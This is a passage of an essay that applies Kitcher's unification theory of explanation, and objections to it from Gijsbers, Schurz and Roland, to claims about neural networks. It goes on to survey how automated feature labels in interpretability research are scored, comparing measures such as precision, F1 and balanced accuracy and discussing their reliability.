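This test rules out "p, therefore p", even if only a few sentences may replace p. It also rules out the God pattern, whose conclusion is just F, because the pattern yields any sentence if any sentence may replace F. Allowing only sentences about the weather would make the pattern more stringent, but it would still fail, because the test does not depend on the filling instructions.

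Schurz (2014), in *Unification and Explanation*, proposes a version with more detailed premises, in which whatever God wants happens provided that God has white hair, and God wants P and has white hair. Schurz argues that the added detail makes the pattern more stringent, so Kitcher would have to accept it as unifying. This is a good objection to relying on stringency alone, but the idle-vocabulary requirement rejects this version too, because the conclusion is still just P.

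### Gijsbers's two objections

The requirement rejects exactly the patterns whose conclusion is a single letter standing for a sentence. If the conclusion contains any fixed words, all the derived sentences will contain them, so the pattern can't yield every sentence. Gijsbers argues that this makes the requirement both too strict and too lenient.

It is too strict because it bans ordinary logical inferences, such as "α; if α then β; therefore β". For example, one could explain why a rose is red by saying that John planted it and he plants only red roses. Gijsbers regards this as a perfectly good explanation, although it relies only on logic.

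Kitcher could reply that the rose argument also fits a more specific pattern, "y planted x; y plants only roses of colour C; therefore x is a rose of colour C". Its conclusion contains fixed words, so the requirement permits this pattern.

Gijsbers also has a more general argument. If we can explain p and we can explain q, then surely we can explain "p and q", and the same should hold for anything else that follows logically from what we can explain. Kitcher's theory could allow for this in three ways:

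- It could add a pattern for every valid form of inference. There are infinitely many, so no set of patterns would unify anything, and the idle-vocabulary requirement would reject some of them anyway.
- It could add one general pattern, "α, therefore β", where β must follow logically from α. The requirement rejects this pattern.
- It could leave logical inferences out of the count of patterns. But self-derivations are logical inferences, so the best system would then consist entirely of them.

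Kitcher could avoid this objection by denying that we need to explain every logical consequence. "Salt dissolves in water or the moon is made of cheese" follows from "salt dissolves in water", but it is not obvious that a theory of explanation has to cover it. Kitcher needs a restriction of this kind to meet the objection, and he did not provide one.

The requirement is too lenient because it permits some self-derivations. Gijsbers's example is:

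- α is bigger than the moon.
- Therefore, α is bigger than the moon.

The filling instructions allow only objects that we can show to be bigger than the moon using some genuine pattern. For example, an astronomer might use measured diameters to show this for Mars and Jupiter. Loosening the instructions never lets us derive "salt dissolves in water", because every conclusion still contains "is bigger than the moon". The pattern therefore meets the requirement. We can convert a whole body of science in this way if the conclusions of the original patterns contain some fixed words.

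In *Metaphysical Explanation*, Baron and Norton defend Kitcher on self-derivations by pointing out that these patterns depend entirely on their filling instructions and not on the words of the premise. That is a fair description of the moon pattern, but the requirement as Kitcher wrote it doesn't detect this. Banning premises identical to the conclusion would not be enough, because one could still write "the moon is smaller than Mars, therefore Mars is bigger than the moon".

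The same weakness affects catch-all claims about networks. "The model does pattern matching" can be written as:

- The model matched a pattern that calls for output O.
- The model gives whatever output the matched pattern calls for.
- Therefore, the model gives output O.

This catch-all pattern yields every possible output but no sentences about salt or planets, so it passes Kitcher's test. A natural repair is to ask whether the loosened pattern could yield any output, rather than any sentence. The revised test rejects the catch-all, but it also rejects the induction-head account, which applies to any tokens A and B and so can predict any token.

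The two differ in how we know their premises. Before the model produces any output, we can check whether B followed A earlier in the text. But we can tell which pattern the model matched only by looking at its output. The idle-vocabulary requirement doesn't account for this difference.

### Charging for hypotheses

In 1994, Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert proposed a theory that builds on Friedman's idea of reducing the number of unexplained facts, so in their theory it matters what one has to assume to derive a conclusion.

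The first step is to split a person's beliefs into their smallest parts, so that "p and not q" becomes "p" and "not q". Otherwise, one could "unify" any number of laws by joining them with "and" and calling the result a single law. Splitting beliefs also answers Gijsbers's argument about logical consequences, since "p and q" no longer needs its own explanation.

Each part is either basic or derived from basic ones, and Schurz gives the following rules for the gains and costs:

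| Type of belief | Basic | Derived |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | No cost | A gain, which is smaller if the derivation is only probable or doesn't cite causes |
| Hypothesis | A cost, which is higher for more complex hypotheses | No cost if the derivation is certain and cites causes; otherwise part of the cost remains |

A new hypothesis costs more than one derived observation gains, so it is worth adding only if it helps to derive many observations.

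Schurz and Lambert give no exact values, so suppose, for illustration, that each observation we derive adds 1 point, each law subtracts 10, and each hypothesis about a particular wish of God subtracts 2. If a scientific law lets us derive 100 observations from other observations, the total is 100 − 10 = 90. To derive the same 100 observations from God's will, we need the law that whatever God wills obtains and 100 separate hypotheses about what God willed. The total is then 100 − 10 − 200 = −110, and each further observation lowers it by 1. The white-haired version scores even lower because it needs more hypotheses.

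Deriving a statement from itself does not increase unification. If "Mars is bigger than the moon" can be derived only from that same statement, it still counts as basic. Gijsbers accepts that this rule solves the problem of spurious unification, but rejects the theory as an account of explanation. Schurz now treats unification as one typical property of explanations, along with making an event expectable and citing its causes. He does not claim that it is necessary or sufficient.

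The theory also discourages explaining one puzzling fact by another that is just as puzzling. In Schurz's example, Peter is flying past a third-floor window because he flew past the fifth-floor window one second earlier. This explanation is true, cites a cause and would have let us predict the event, but it leaves us just as puzzled. "The last layer favoured this word because the layer before it did" has the same fault.

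The theory separates the two accounts of networks that the repaired test could not. "The model does pattern matching" requires a new hypothesis for every output, about which pattern the model matched. The induction-head account requires hypotheses about a few heads, and these can be reused for every repeated sequence. Its other premise, that B followed A in the text, is an observation, so it adds no hypothesis.

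The theory still leaves a lot to judgement. Without exact values, it gives only a partial ordering, as Kitcher's does, and we have to decide which hypotheses are more complex.

### Roland's God problem

"God willed it" is a poor explanation by several of these standards, but Roland describes a version that is much harder to exclude. Instead of replacing the patterns that scientists use, it adds God to all of them. Applied to COMMON DESCENT, the result for bats and whales is:

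- God willed that bats and whales be descended from an early group of mammals.
- God willed that those early mammals produce milk.
- God willed that the ability to produce milk be heritable.
- God willed that nothing remove this ability on the way to bats or on the way to whales.
- Whatever God wills obtains.
- Therefore, bats and whales produce milk.

Roland calls a pattern changed in this way "redeemed". Suppose one group of scientists uses the ordinary patterns and another uses only redeemed ones. Both groups can derive the same conclusions, because redemption changes only the premises. They have the same number of patterns, since each ordinary pattern has one redeemed counterpart. Their patterns are also equally stringent, because any way of filling in the letters of a pattern gives a way of filling in the letters of its counterpart.

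Redeemed patterns are not catch-alls. Like the original, redeemed COMMON DESCENT can't explain why bats and birds both have wings. Their common ancestor had no wings, so someone who believes that whatever God wills happens can't say that God willed it to have them. The idle-vocabulary requirement has no effect either, because the conclusion is still about a trait that two groups share.

The redeemed patterns may even have more unifying power. Kitcher wrote in 1981 that a set of patterns unifies more if its patterns share a common core, meaning a smaller pattern that each contains. All redeemed patterns share a common form, and Roland argues that a shared form should count too.

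Roland considers four replies on Kitcher's behalf.

The first is that God is an idle part of the theory. Kitcher had used a similar idea against Larry Laudan, who argued that current theories are probably wrong because successful past theories turned out to be wrong. Kitcher answered that the mistaken parts of those theories had contributed nothing to their successful explanations. But he counts something as contributing if the successful patterns refer to it, and the redeemed patterns refer to God in every premise. The ordinary patterns don't, but using them as the standard assumes that they are better.

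An appeal to simplicity runs into the same difficulty. Roland asks in what sense God is superfluous, since removing God does not reduce the number of patterns, make them more stringent or yield more conclusions. Kitcher also cannot say that the theory contains one entity too many, because on his view the best patterns determine which entities and mechanisms we should accept.

Another reply is that genuine unification requires a common core, whereas the redeemed patterns share only an outer form. Roland points out that Kitcher did not mention cores in his later accounts, and that scientific patterns may have shared no core early in the history of science. He also asks why a core should count for more than an outer form. Suppose nine patterns fall into three groups of three, each group with its own core. After redemption, all nine share an outer form, and they still have three cores because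 redeeming a pattern also redeems any smaller pattern inside it.

Finally, one might object that God's will is arbitrary, so bringing it into science produces chaos. A believer can answer that the world has been orderly so far, which is evidence about what God wills. They might also say that a perfect and benevolent God would want us to have a stable world.

### Dropping idle clauses

Kitcher has a better reply than these four, based on two rules about simplifying derivations. One is in his 1981 paper. As *Metaphysical Explanation* reports it, if two patterns have the same conclusions and are equally stringent, we should prefer the one with fewer premises. Redeemed COMMON DESCENT has five premises and the original has four, so the original is preferable under this rule.

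However, a believer can easily remove the pattern's extra premise, that whatever God wills happens, by writing "God brought it about that" instead of "God willed that". If God brought it about that early mammals produced milk, it follows from the meaning of the words that they produced milk.

Kitcher deals with a case like this in his 1989 essay. Only some table salt is hexed, but all of it is *hexable*, assuming that a magician can cast the spell on any sample just by thinking of it and muttering some words. Somebody might then offer this explanation:

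- This sample of table salt is hexable.
- Somebody put it in water.
- Whenever anyone puts hexable table salt in water, it dissolves.
- Therefore, the sample dissolved.

This explanation covers all salt, whereas one that cites the hex covers only hexed salt and needs a second pattern for the rest. Its supporter could also rewrite all of chemistry to apply to "hexable substances" without changing the number of patterns or losing any conclusions.

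Kitcher answers that "hexable" would then be an idle clause in every derivation, as if chemists had added that each substance is identical to itself. He appeals to a principle of simplification, under which we should drop such clauses.

We can test the redeemed patterns the same way. If we delete "God brought it about that" from every line, we get COMMON DESCENT, and the conclusion still follows. This test seems to avoid Roland's charge of circularity, because we can check whether the conclusion follows without first deciding which patterns are better.

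The reply has limits. Kitcher concedes in a note that a clause of this kind may be only a "harmless irrelevancy", which makes an explanation untidy but not clearly a failure. The principle can also remove real causes from an explanation. Suppose a community has only ever struck matches in air. Its members could explain why a match lit by saying that it was dry, that somebody struck it and that oxygen was present. But the derivation works without mentioning oxygen, because every dry match they have struck has lit. On their evidence, "oxygen was present" looks as irrelevant as "hexable", and they could discover the difference only by striking a match without air.

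### Causes and a world that isn't unified

Roland's own solution is causal realism, the view that the world has a causal order independent of how we organise our beliefs. A causal realist can say that common descent causes bats and whales to share traits, that God plays no part, and that the redeemed patterns therefore contain an idle element. This judgement does not rely on unifying power, so it avoids the circularity.

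Kitcher had rejected this view because he could not see how we would get evidence about such a causal order. Roland replies that we have access to it through natural kinds, which are groups of things that really behave alike, and that inductions about these kinds tend to succeed because they follow the causal order. He presents this as a possible solution, not as a conclusive argument.

Causal realism doesn't solve the problem by itself, because it implies that there is a fact about whether God's will is among the causes, but not what that fact is. The believer in redeemed patterns presumably thinks God's will is the most important cause. Settling the matter requires evidence about which factors make a difference.

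The philosopher David Lewis raised a related problem for Kitcher by asking what happens if the world isn't unified. Kitcher holds that a factor is relevant to explaining something if it appears in the derivations that best unify our beliefs, and that all causes are relevant in this sense. But in a messy world, the best unification might leave out some of the real causes. Kitcher describes an "obsessive unifier" who produces neat derivations while the actual causes are quite different.

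According to Roland, one of Kitcher's replies, from 1995, is that scientists can see when no single pattern has true instances that cover all the cases, and that they then use several patterns. This reply works against a unifier who forces different cases into one pattern. It doesn't work against redeemed patterns, because from the believer's point of view they have a true instance wherever the ordinary patterns do.

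In his main reply, Kitcher denies that there are causal truths independent of our search for order. He holds that the correct explanations are the ones scientists would accept in the limit, if they kept revising their beliefs rationally and indefinitely. On his view, the idea of a cause missing from all of these explanations makes no sense. He adds that the world could still be messy, because even in the limit scientists might need a very large number of patterns.

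This gives little help to anyone judging a claim about a network today, whatever its merits as philosophy. Researchers can already find causes that a neat account omits. In one 70-million-parameter model, for instance, removing a block of ordinary neurons affected copying more than removing the best induction head did. Researchers learned that those neurons mattered by removing them, without first comparing the unifying power of different theories. Kitcher could still say that a complete science of networks would include the neurons.

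Kitcher's worry about evidence for causes is also less pressing for neural networks than for the evolution of mammals, which nobody can rerun with one factor changed. Anyone with access to a network's internal activity can run it twice on the same text and change a single component the second time.

### A prefix for circuit accounts

Roland wrote about science in general, but an account of a neural network is easy to redeem in the same way. The table adds the words "the model pattern-matches that" to each step of the induction-head account.

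| | Original account | With the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | The text contains A followed by B, and A has just appeared again. | The model pattern-matches that the text contains A followed by B, and that A has just appeared again. |
| First step | An earlier head has copied information about A into the position of B. | The model pattern-matches that an earlier head has copied information about A into the position of B. |
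| Second step | The induction head attends to B. | The model pattern-matches that the induction head attends to B. |
| Third step | The induction head raises the score of B. | The model pattern-matches that the induction head raises the score of B. |
| Added premise | None | Whatever the model pattern-matches is the case. |
| Conclusion | The model becomes more likely to predict B. | The same |

The wording is clumsy, but smoother versions, such as "through pattern matching, the induction head attends to B", have the same structure. All the evidence and successful predictions belong to the original account, but a reader could easily conclude that the experiments on induction heads had shown that the model works by pattern matching.

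The checks described so far give different results for the prefix:

| Check | Does it detect the prefix? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of conclusions | No | The conclusions are the same. |
| Number of patterns | No | One pattern has replaced another. |
| Stringency | No | The same texts, tokens and heads fit both versions. |
| Idle-vocabulary requirement | No | The conclusion still has fixed words in it. |
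| Projectable predicates | No | The prefix doesn't join unrelated cases, so observed instances support predictions as well as they did before. |
| Fewer premises | Yes, at first | There is an extra premise, but rewording can remove it. |
| Charging for hypotheses | Yes | The prefixed statements are more complex, and they derive nothing new. |
| Dropping idle clauses | Yes | The conclusion still follows without the prefix. |

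Despite its name, the idle-vocabulary requirement fails here because it tests only what a pattern could derive, and the original account already limits that. Detecting the prefix requires checking whether each part of the premises is needed.

The last two checks depend partly on wording. Suppose somebody coins the verb "matchcopy", defined as copying by means of pattern matching, and writes that an earlier head has matchcopied information about A. There is now no separate phrase to delete, and the sentence is no longer than the original. We could insist on replacing the new verb with its definition, but scientists often introduce technical terms, and we can't reject one just because it is new.

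### Removing or changing the named factor

An experiment can avoid this dependence on wording. We can test whether a hex affects how salt dissolves by putting hexed and unhexed salt in water and comparing them. The result doesn't depend on what we call the hex. For a network, we can similarly remove or change the component that an explanation names, leave everything else alone, and see whether the behaviour changes.

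The induction-head account allows such experiments because it names particular heads. When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of the models' in-context learning disappeared. So in those models, the term "induction head" refers to components that in-context learning largely depends on.

It is not clear what to remove from the network to test whether "pattern matching" adds anything to the explanation. If the phrase is just another name for the three steps, it adds no further cause, and there is nothing else to remove. If it means something more, its supporters have to say which part of the network carries it out. Researchers could then disable that part while leaving the induction circuit intact. If the model copied as well as before, they would have evidence that the extra factor does not contribute to copying.

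Experiments are also necessary because two accounts can pass every formal check equally well, as the accounts of the two kinds of induction head do. In the usual kind, the information that leads the head to B is at the position of B, whereas in the kind that Olsson and colleagues saw signs of in GPT-2, it is at the second A. Both accounts explain why the model predicts B and describe definite steps, and neither contains a phrase that adds nothing to the explanation.

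To tell the two kinds of induction head apart, a researcher could erase what earlier heads wrote at the position of B but keep the record of B itself. The usual kind should then no longer find B, while the other kind still should, because the information it needs is at the second A.

Removing almost any part of a network can do some damage, so researchers need to compare that damage with the effect of removing other parts, as Yin and Steinhardt did with randomly chosen heads. A component can also matter even if removing it changes nothing, because another may take over. In Llama-2-7b, for example, either token or concept induction heads were enough to copy ordinary English words, so someone who removed only one set might have concluded that it played no part.

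Some factors are also impossible to remove in any experiment. If every substance is hexable, we can't compare hexable salt with salt that isn't. Likewise, we have nothing to compare if supporters of a claim about networks count any change a researcher makes as another kind of pattern matching. The only check left is to delete the words "pattern matching" and see whether we can still derive everything we could before.

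## Scoring a feature label so that breadth costs something

Even a vague feature label leads to predictions, unlike the words "pattern matching" added to the account of induction heads. A broad label leads to many predictions, so there are many chances for it to be wrong. Whether wrong predictions lower the label's score depends on how researchers test it and which errors they count.

### Four ways to test a label

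Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the first widely used scoring method, simulation, when they labelled GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023. A language model reads the label and a passage, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used only ten passages per neuron, five containing its strongest activations and five chosen at random.

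*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposed cheaper ways to score labels. Each feature of a sparse autoencoder is inactive on nearly all text, so the paper argues that a label should mainly tell us whether the feature is active, not how strongly. In detection, a language model reads the label and several passages, and decides for each passage whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the model reads the label and passages with some tokens marked, and decides for each passage whether the marked tokens activate the feature.

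They estimate that scoring 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs $588 with detection, $676 with fuzzing and about $3,600 with the cheaper form of simulation. They also asked people to rate 81 labels. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings (rank correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

The fourth method, generation, starts from the label instead of the feature's record. A language model writes new passages that fit the label, and researchers check whether they activate the feature in the network. This method can detect a label that is too broad. If the label is "nouns" but the feature is active on only some nouns, the passages will include words like "table" and "kitchen" that don't activate it. The method is much worse at detecting a label that is too narrow. If a feature is active on all pets and its label is "dogs", every generated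 passage about dogs will activate it.

### What each measure counts

Four measures are common. In the definitions below, a label "fits" a token if it implies that the feature is active there.

- **Precision** is the share of the tokens the label fits on which the feature is active.
- **Recall** is the share of the tokens on which the feature is active that the label fits.
- **F1** combines the two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
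- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of recall and the share of inactive tokens that the label correctly excludes.

(Some researchers treat the feature as a prediction of the label instead, which swaps precision and recall.)

In an invented example, a feature is active on 100 of a text's 10,000 tokens. The table shows scores for the nested labels "kinship words", "nouns" and "any word".

| Label | Tokens it fits | Active tokens among them | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
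|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kinship words" | 120 | 90 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| "Nouns" | 2,000 | 100 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| "Any word" | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

"Nouns" fits 2,000 tokens, but the feature is active on only 100 of them. Precision is therefore 5%, which sharply lowers F1. Balanced accuracy falls much less because the 1,900 mistakes are only about 19% of the 9,900 inactive tokens, so "nouns" scores just 0.05 below "kinship words". Recall doesn't count these mistakes at all, so recall alone would rank even "any word" above "kinship words".

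F1 isn't enough if active tokens make up a much larger share of the test than of ordinary text. Suppose we test the 100 active tokens and only 100 of the inactive ones, chosen at random. "Nouns" now fits about 19 inactive tokens instead of 1,900, so its F1 rises from 0.10 to 0.91, even though the label and the feature haven't changed. The correlation between its yes-or-no predictions and the feature's activity also rises, from 0.20 to 0.82.

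Detection and fuzzing often use samples like this. For example, Paulo and colleagues compared ways of writing labels by scoring each feature on 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples. With equal numbers of each, the share of correct answers equals balanced accuracy. In a fuzzing test with the proportions above, "nouns" would score about 0.90.

Detection would give the label "nouns" a low score, because nearly every passage contains a noun. But it can give a high score to a label that is much too broad for the feature and still rarely fits ordinary text. Suppose that in every 1,000 passages, a feature is active in one, and its label fits that passage and 19 others. The feature is inactive in 95% of the passages the label fits, yet the label would score about 0.99 on a detection test with equal numbers of active and random inactive passages.

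### Testing with near misses

One remedy is to choose inactive examples that resemble the active ones. In the invented example, we could replace the 100 random inactive tokens with 100 inactive nouns. "Nouns" fits all of them, so its accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. "Kinship words" fits only one or two of them and still scores 0.94.

A test should include random text as well as near misses. If every inactive token in the test is a noun, the label "kinship words and verbs" scores as well as "kinship words", because the test includes no verbs that the broader label would get wrong. Researchers also need some idea of the rival label to choose near misses. To separate "kinship words" from "words for people", they need tokens such as "teacher" and "plumber", which may be rare in a random sample of nouns. Paulo and colleagues say the choice of non-activating examples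 still needs work.

Showing the labelling model a wider range of activating passages doesn't solve the problem. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest activations were concise and specific but often failed to cover weaker ones. Labels based on the whole range covered more but were sometimes too broad to be informative. A test that used only the strongest activations would not reveal that a label fails to cover weaker ones, and a test without near misses might not reveal that a label is too broad.

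### Two checks on the measures themselves

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 measures within one framework. They reduce every test to two lists of numbers with one entry per input. The first records how active the neuron or feature is, and the second records whether the label fits. Each measure is a formula that turns the two lists into a score. Tests can also differ in the dataset, the size of the inputs (such as a whole passage or a single token), and who or what decides whether the label fits.

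Many studies of image networks show people the pictures that most activate a neuron and ask whether the label fits them. These studies measure only recall, because people never see pictures that leave the neuron inactive. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The labels "pet" and "animal" both get perfect recall, while "pet", "dog" and "cat" get perfect precision.

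They then devised two checks that any sound measure should pass. The missing-labels test removes a correct label from a random half of the inputs it fits, which makes it too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the label to random inputs until it covers twice as many, which makes it too broad. The score should fall in both tests. A measure passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of the neurons. They ran the checks on real neurons in eight vision and language settings, and on simulated neurons that matched their labels perfectly.

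| Result | Measures |
|---|---|
| Pass both tests | F1, intersection over union, correlation, cosine similarity, area under the precision–recall curve |
| Fail the missing-labels test, so they tolerate labels that are too narrow | Precision, difference in mean activation |
| Fail the extra-labels test, so they tolerate labels that are too broad | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlation with oversampling of strong activations |
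| Fail both tests | Ordinary accuracy, Spearman rank correlation |

Intersection over union divides the number of inputs where the label fits and the feature is active by the number where at least one is true. AUC is the chance that the label fits a random active input better than a random inactive one, with ties counting as half.

Most of the failures come from rare features. Let γ be the share of inputs on which a feature is active, and start with a perfect label. Doubling the number of inputs it fits halves its precision and leaves its recall at 1, so F1 falls from 1 to 2/3 whatever γ is. Balanced accuracy falls by only

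γ / (2(1 − γ))

This is about 0.056 for a feature active on 10% of inputs, 0.005 at 1% and 0.0005 at 0.1%. Sparse autoencoders are designed to produce rare features, so balanced accuracy is least useful for the features researchers most need to score.

The sample matters as much as the formula. In the extra-labels test, correlation fell for 99.9% of the real neurons when the inputs were sampled at random. It fell for only 60% when half of the sample was made up of the inputs that activated the neuron most strongly, as in simulation.

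Randomly added inputs are an artificial kind of breadth, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tried real categories. For neurons in an image classifier, they replaced each correct label with the next broader category in WordNet, a database of word meanings. Balanced accuracy fell for 65% of the neurons, compared with none when the additions were random, but it still failed the 90% standard. No measure that failed with random additions passed with the broader categories.

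They advise against relying on any measure that fails either test, and recommend testing labels on different data from that used to write them. Researchers can still oversample strong activations to save money if they correct for it. In the invented example, each of the 100 random inactive tokens stands for 99 tokens in the full text, so counting each one 99 times brings the F1 of "nouns" back down to 0.10.

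Passing both tests doesn't prove that a measure is good. Cosine similarity passes, but its results change greatly if a constant is added to all of a neuron's activations. Oikarinen and colleagues also checked how well each measure picked out the correct labels of neurons whose function was already known. Correlation did best, with an average of 0.88 out of 1, but F1 (0.81) was barely ahead of balanced accuracy (0.80). The case against balanced accuracy therefore rests mainly on the extra-labels test.

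### Errors in labels that scored well

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6%.

To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron was active. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label fitted them.

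The labels had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. On average, about a third of the words that fitted a label didn't activate its neuron, and the label missed half of the words that did. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Labels with higher simulation scores were no more accurate. The correlation between simulation score and F1 was −0.1, although the simulation scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation less likely.

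Huang and colleagues explain how such a label can get a high simulation score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label implies is false, but a test can reveal this only if it includes "2001". The five passages with the strongest activations are included because they contain "2000". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the label will almost always get a perfect score.

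The figures omit some problems caused by vagueness, because the researchers removed sentences when it was unclear whether the label applied. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which may or may not cover pasta. Others name a broad category and then a narrower one, such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which makes it unclear whether the label predicts activity on a question mark.

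In Kitcher's terms, these labels have no definite filling instructions. Two researchers could give the same label different scores because they disagree about what it covers, and someone defending the label can switch to a narrow reading when the broad one fails. It would help to write down some borderline cases, and whether the label covers them, before looking at the feature's activity. Huang and colleagues suggest going further and replacing English with a formal language, such as a programming language.

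### Scores that change with the sample

A small difference between two scores may also be due to chance. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored features from sparse autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, after changing one part of the procedure at a time: the body of text, the random draw of passages, the model that wrote the label or the label's exact wording.

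Van der Ben and colleagues measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, where a value below 0.5 counts as poor. When they paraphrased the labels and changed nothing else, detection had a reliability of 0.82 for Pythia and 0.93 for Apertus, but fuzzing had only 0.24 and 0.27. Fuzzing scores therefore depended heavily on how a label was phrased, although fuzzing had agreed best with human ratings in the work of Paulo and colleagues. Van der Ben and colleagues advise against using fuzzing alone.

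Every method gave unreliable scores when passages were redrawn at random from the same text. Detection's reliability fell to 0.18 and 0.07, and simulation's was slightly below zero. For both methods, the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, or less.

In the invented example, the balanced accuracies of "kinship words" and "nouns" differed by only 0.05, a gap that could easily disappear or reverse in a new draw. A larger gap, like the one near misses produce, is less likely to do so. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating each test with several draws and reporting how closely the results agree. Their experiments used one layer of each model and one scoring model, so the exact figures may not hold for other layers or models.

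### Features that skip cases

A label can be too broad even if it describes every activating passage well, because the feature may not activate on other passages that fit the label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without labels. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating passages and asked for ten new ones like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. We can think of this as the precision of an ideal label, which is just specific enough to produce passages like the originals.

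The study used a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of the features tested, 1,347 had automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Among those, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. So about 6% of the features that seemed easy to interpret were inactive on at least half of the new passages.

Poor imitation explains little of the generated passages' failure to activate features. People who didn't know where each passage came from rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate a feature as "indistinguishable" from its activating passages. They gave the same rating to 83% of real activating passages.

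But the 6% may not apply to other features, because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that often stopped activating when a passage was shortened. The excluded features made up 79% of the sample at this size of autoencoder.

One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption. An autoencoder may have one feature for mathematics and another for algebra. Training rewards it for keeping few features active, so the mathematics feature may stay inactive on algebra passages while the algebra feature activates instead. The label "mathematics" is then too broad, even though every passage that activates the feature is mathematical. Average sensitivity was lower in autoencoders with more features.

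In early trials, Tian and colleagues also gave the model an automatically written label, and the new passages then activated the feature less often. They believe some labels were too general and imprecise.

### A vague label or a feature without a single subject

If a label scores badly, we need to know whether to rewrite it or to stop treating the feature as standing for one concept. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four measures to help separate these cases:

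- **Clarity**: do passages generated from the label activate the feature more strongly than ordinary passages do?
- **Responsiveness**: among natural passages, do those that fit the label activate the feature more strongly than those that don't?
- **Purity**: do the feature's strongest activations all fit the label?
- **Faithfulness**: does changing the feature's activity make the network write more about what the label names?

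A language model writes the passages and judges which ones fit. The first three measures can be combined into a diagnosis, as in these cases from *FADE*:

| What is wrong | Scores |
|---|---|
| The label is close but imprecise: "belt" for a feature that responds to "under someone's belt" | Low Clarity, high Responsiveness and Purity |
| The label is much too broad | Low Responsiveness and Purity |
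| The label names the feature's main subject, but the feature also responds to others | Low Purity |
| The feature responds to "each" and to many unrelated words | Lower Clarity and Purity |

The first case shows why generation is useful. "Belt" is too broad, but two of the three scores are high, presumably because few of the natural passages in the test mention other belts. A model asked to write about belts will mention leather and trousers, and the feature will stay inactive on that text.

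Purity can be low either because a label is vague or because a feature has several subjects, so purity alone can't distinguish the two. Narrowing the label can help. Suppose "nouns" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05. If "kinship words" raises precision to 0.75 and recall falls only to 0.90, the original label was vague. But if half of the feature's activity is on kinship words and half is on car parts, narrowing the label to either subject cuts recall to about 0.5, so no single narrow label will work.

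"Kinship words or car parts" would score well in the second case, and Puri and colleagues would accept it because they allow a feature to have several unrelated subjects as long as its label names them all. Under Kitcher's stricter rule about projectable predicates, this label counts as two patterns. The two views are compatible if researchers report both how accurate a label is and how many subjects it needs.

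Puri and colleagues applied the measures to 1,000 random features from one layer of each model they studied. In Gemma 2 2B, labels for autoencoder features had lower average Clarity than labels for neurons (0.57 against 0.67) but higher Purity (0.69 against 0.61). So the features responded to more consistent subjects than the neurons did, but their labels were less exact. Clarity fell to 0.46 in an autoencoder with four times as many features, perhaps because finer distinctions are harder to put into words. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the 10% of labels with the best simulation scores had only slightly better Clarity and Responsiveness than the whole sample, and worse Purity.

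*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that includes human experts in the diagnosis. The experts see a feature's activating passages, labels from three language models and the scores of each label, then assign the feature to one of five categories.

| Category | What is at fault | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | Nothing | The labels capture what the activating passages share. |
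| Missed syntax | The labels | They omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix. |
| Missed context | The labels | They omit a shared topic, domain or tone. |
| Noisy activation | The feature | The activating passages have no coherent pattern. |
| Incoherent splitting | The features | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary. |

Vague labels have no separate category. The label "belt" would probably count as missed context, because it omits the phrase the word has to appear in.

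Incoherent splitting shows up only when someone compares two features. One feature in the study was active on "station", "Stanford" and seemingly every other word beginning with "sta" except "state", and another was active only on "state". Each label looked accurate on its own.

Three experts each used the tool on all 16,384 features of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. Each expert made 138 to 168 judgements, and a classifier extended these to the remaining features. Depending on the expert, 45% to 51% of features fell into the well-explained category and 43% to 46% into noisy activation. Most of the failures therefore seemed to lie in the features themselves, so rewriting their labels would not help.

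Kim and colleagues then compared the experts with a rule that used only the automated scores. On a reference set of 233 features, the rule classed 58% of the noisy features as well-explained and only 10% as noisy. The experts correctly identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a feature has a coherent subject.

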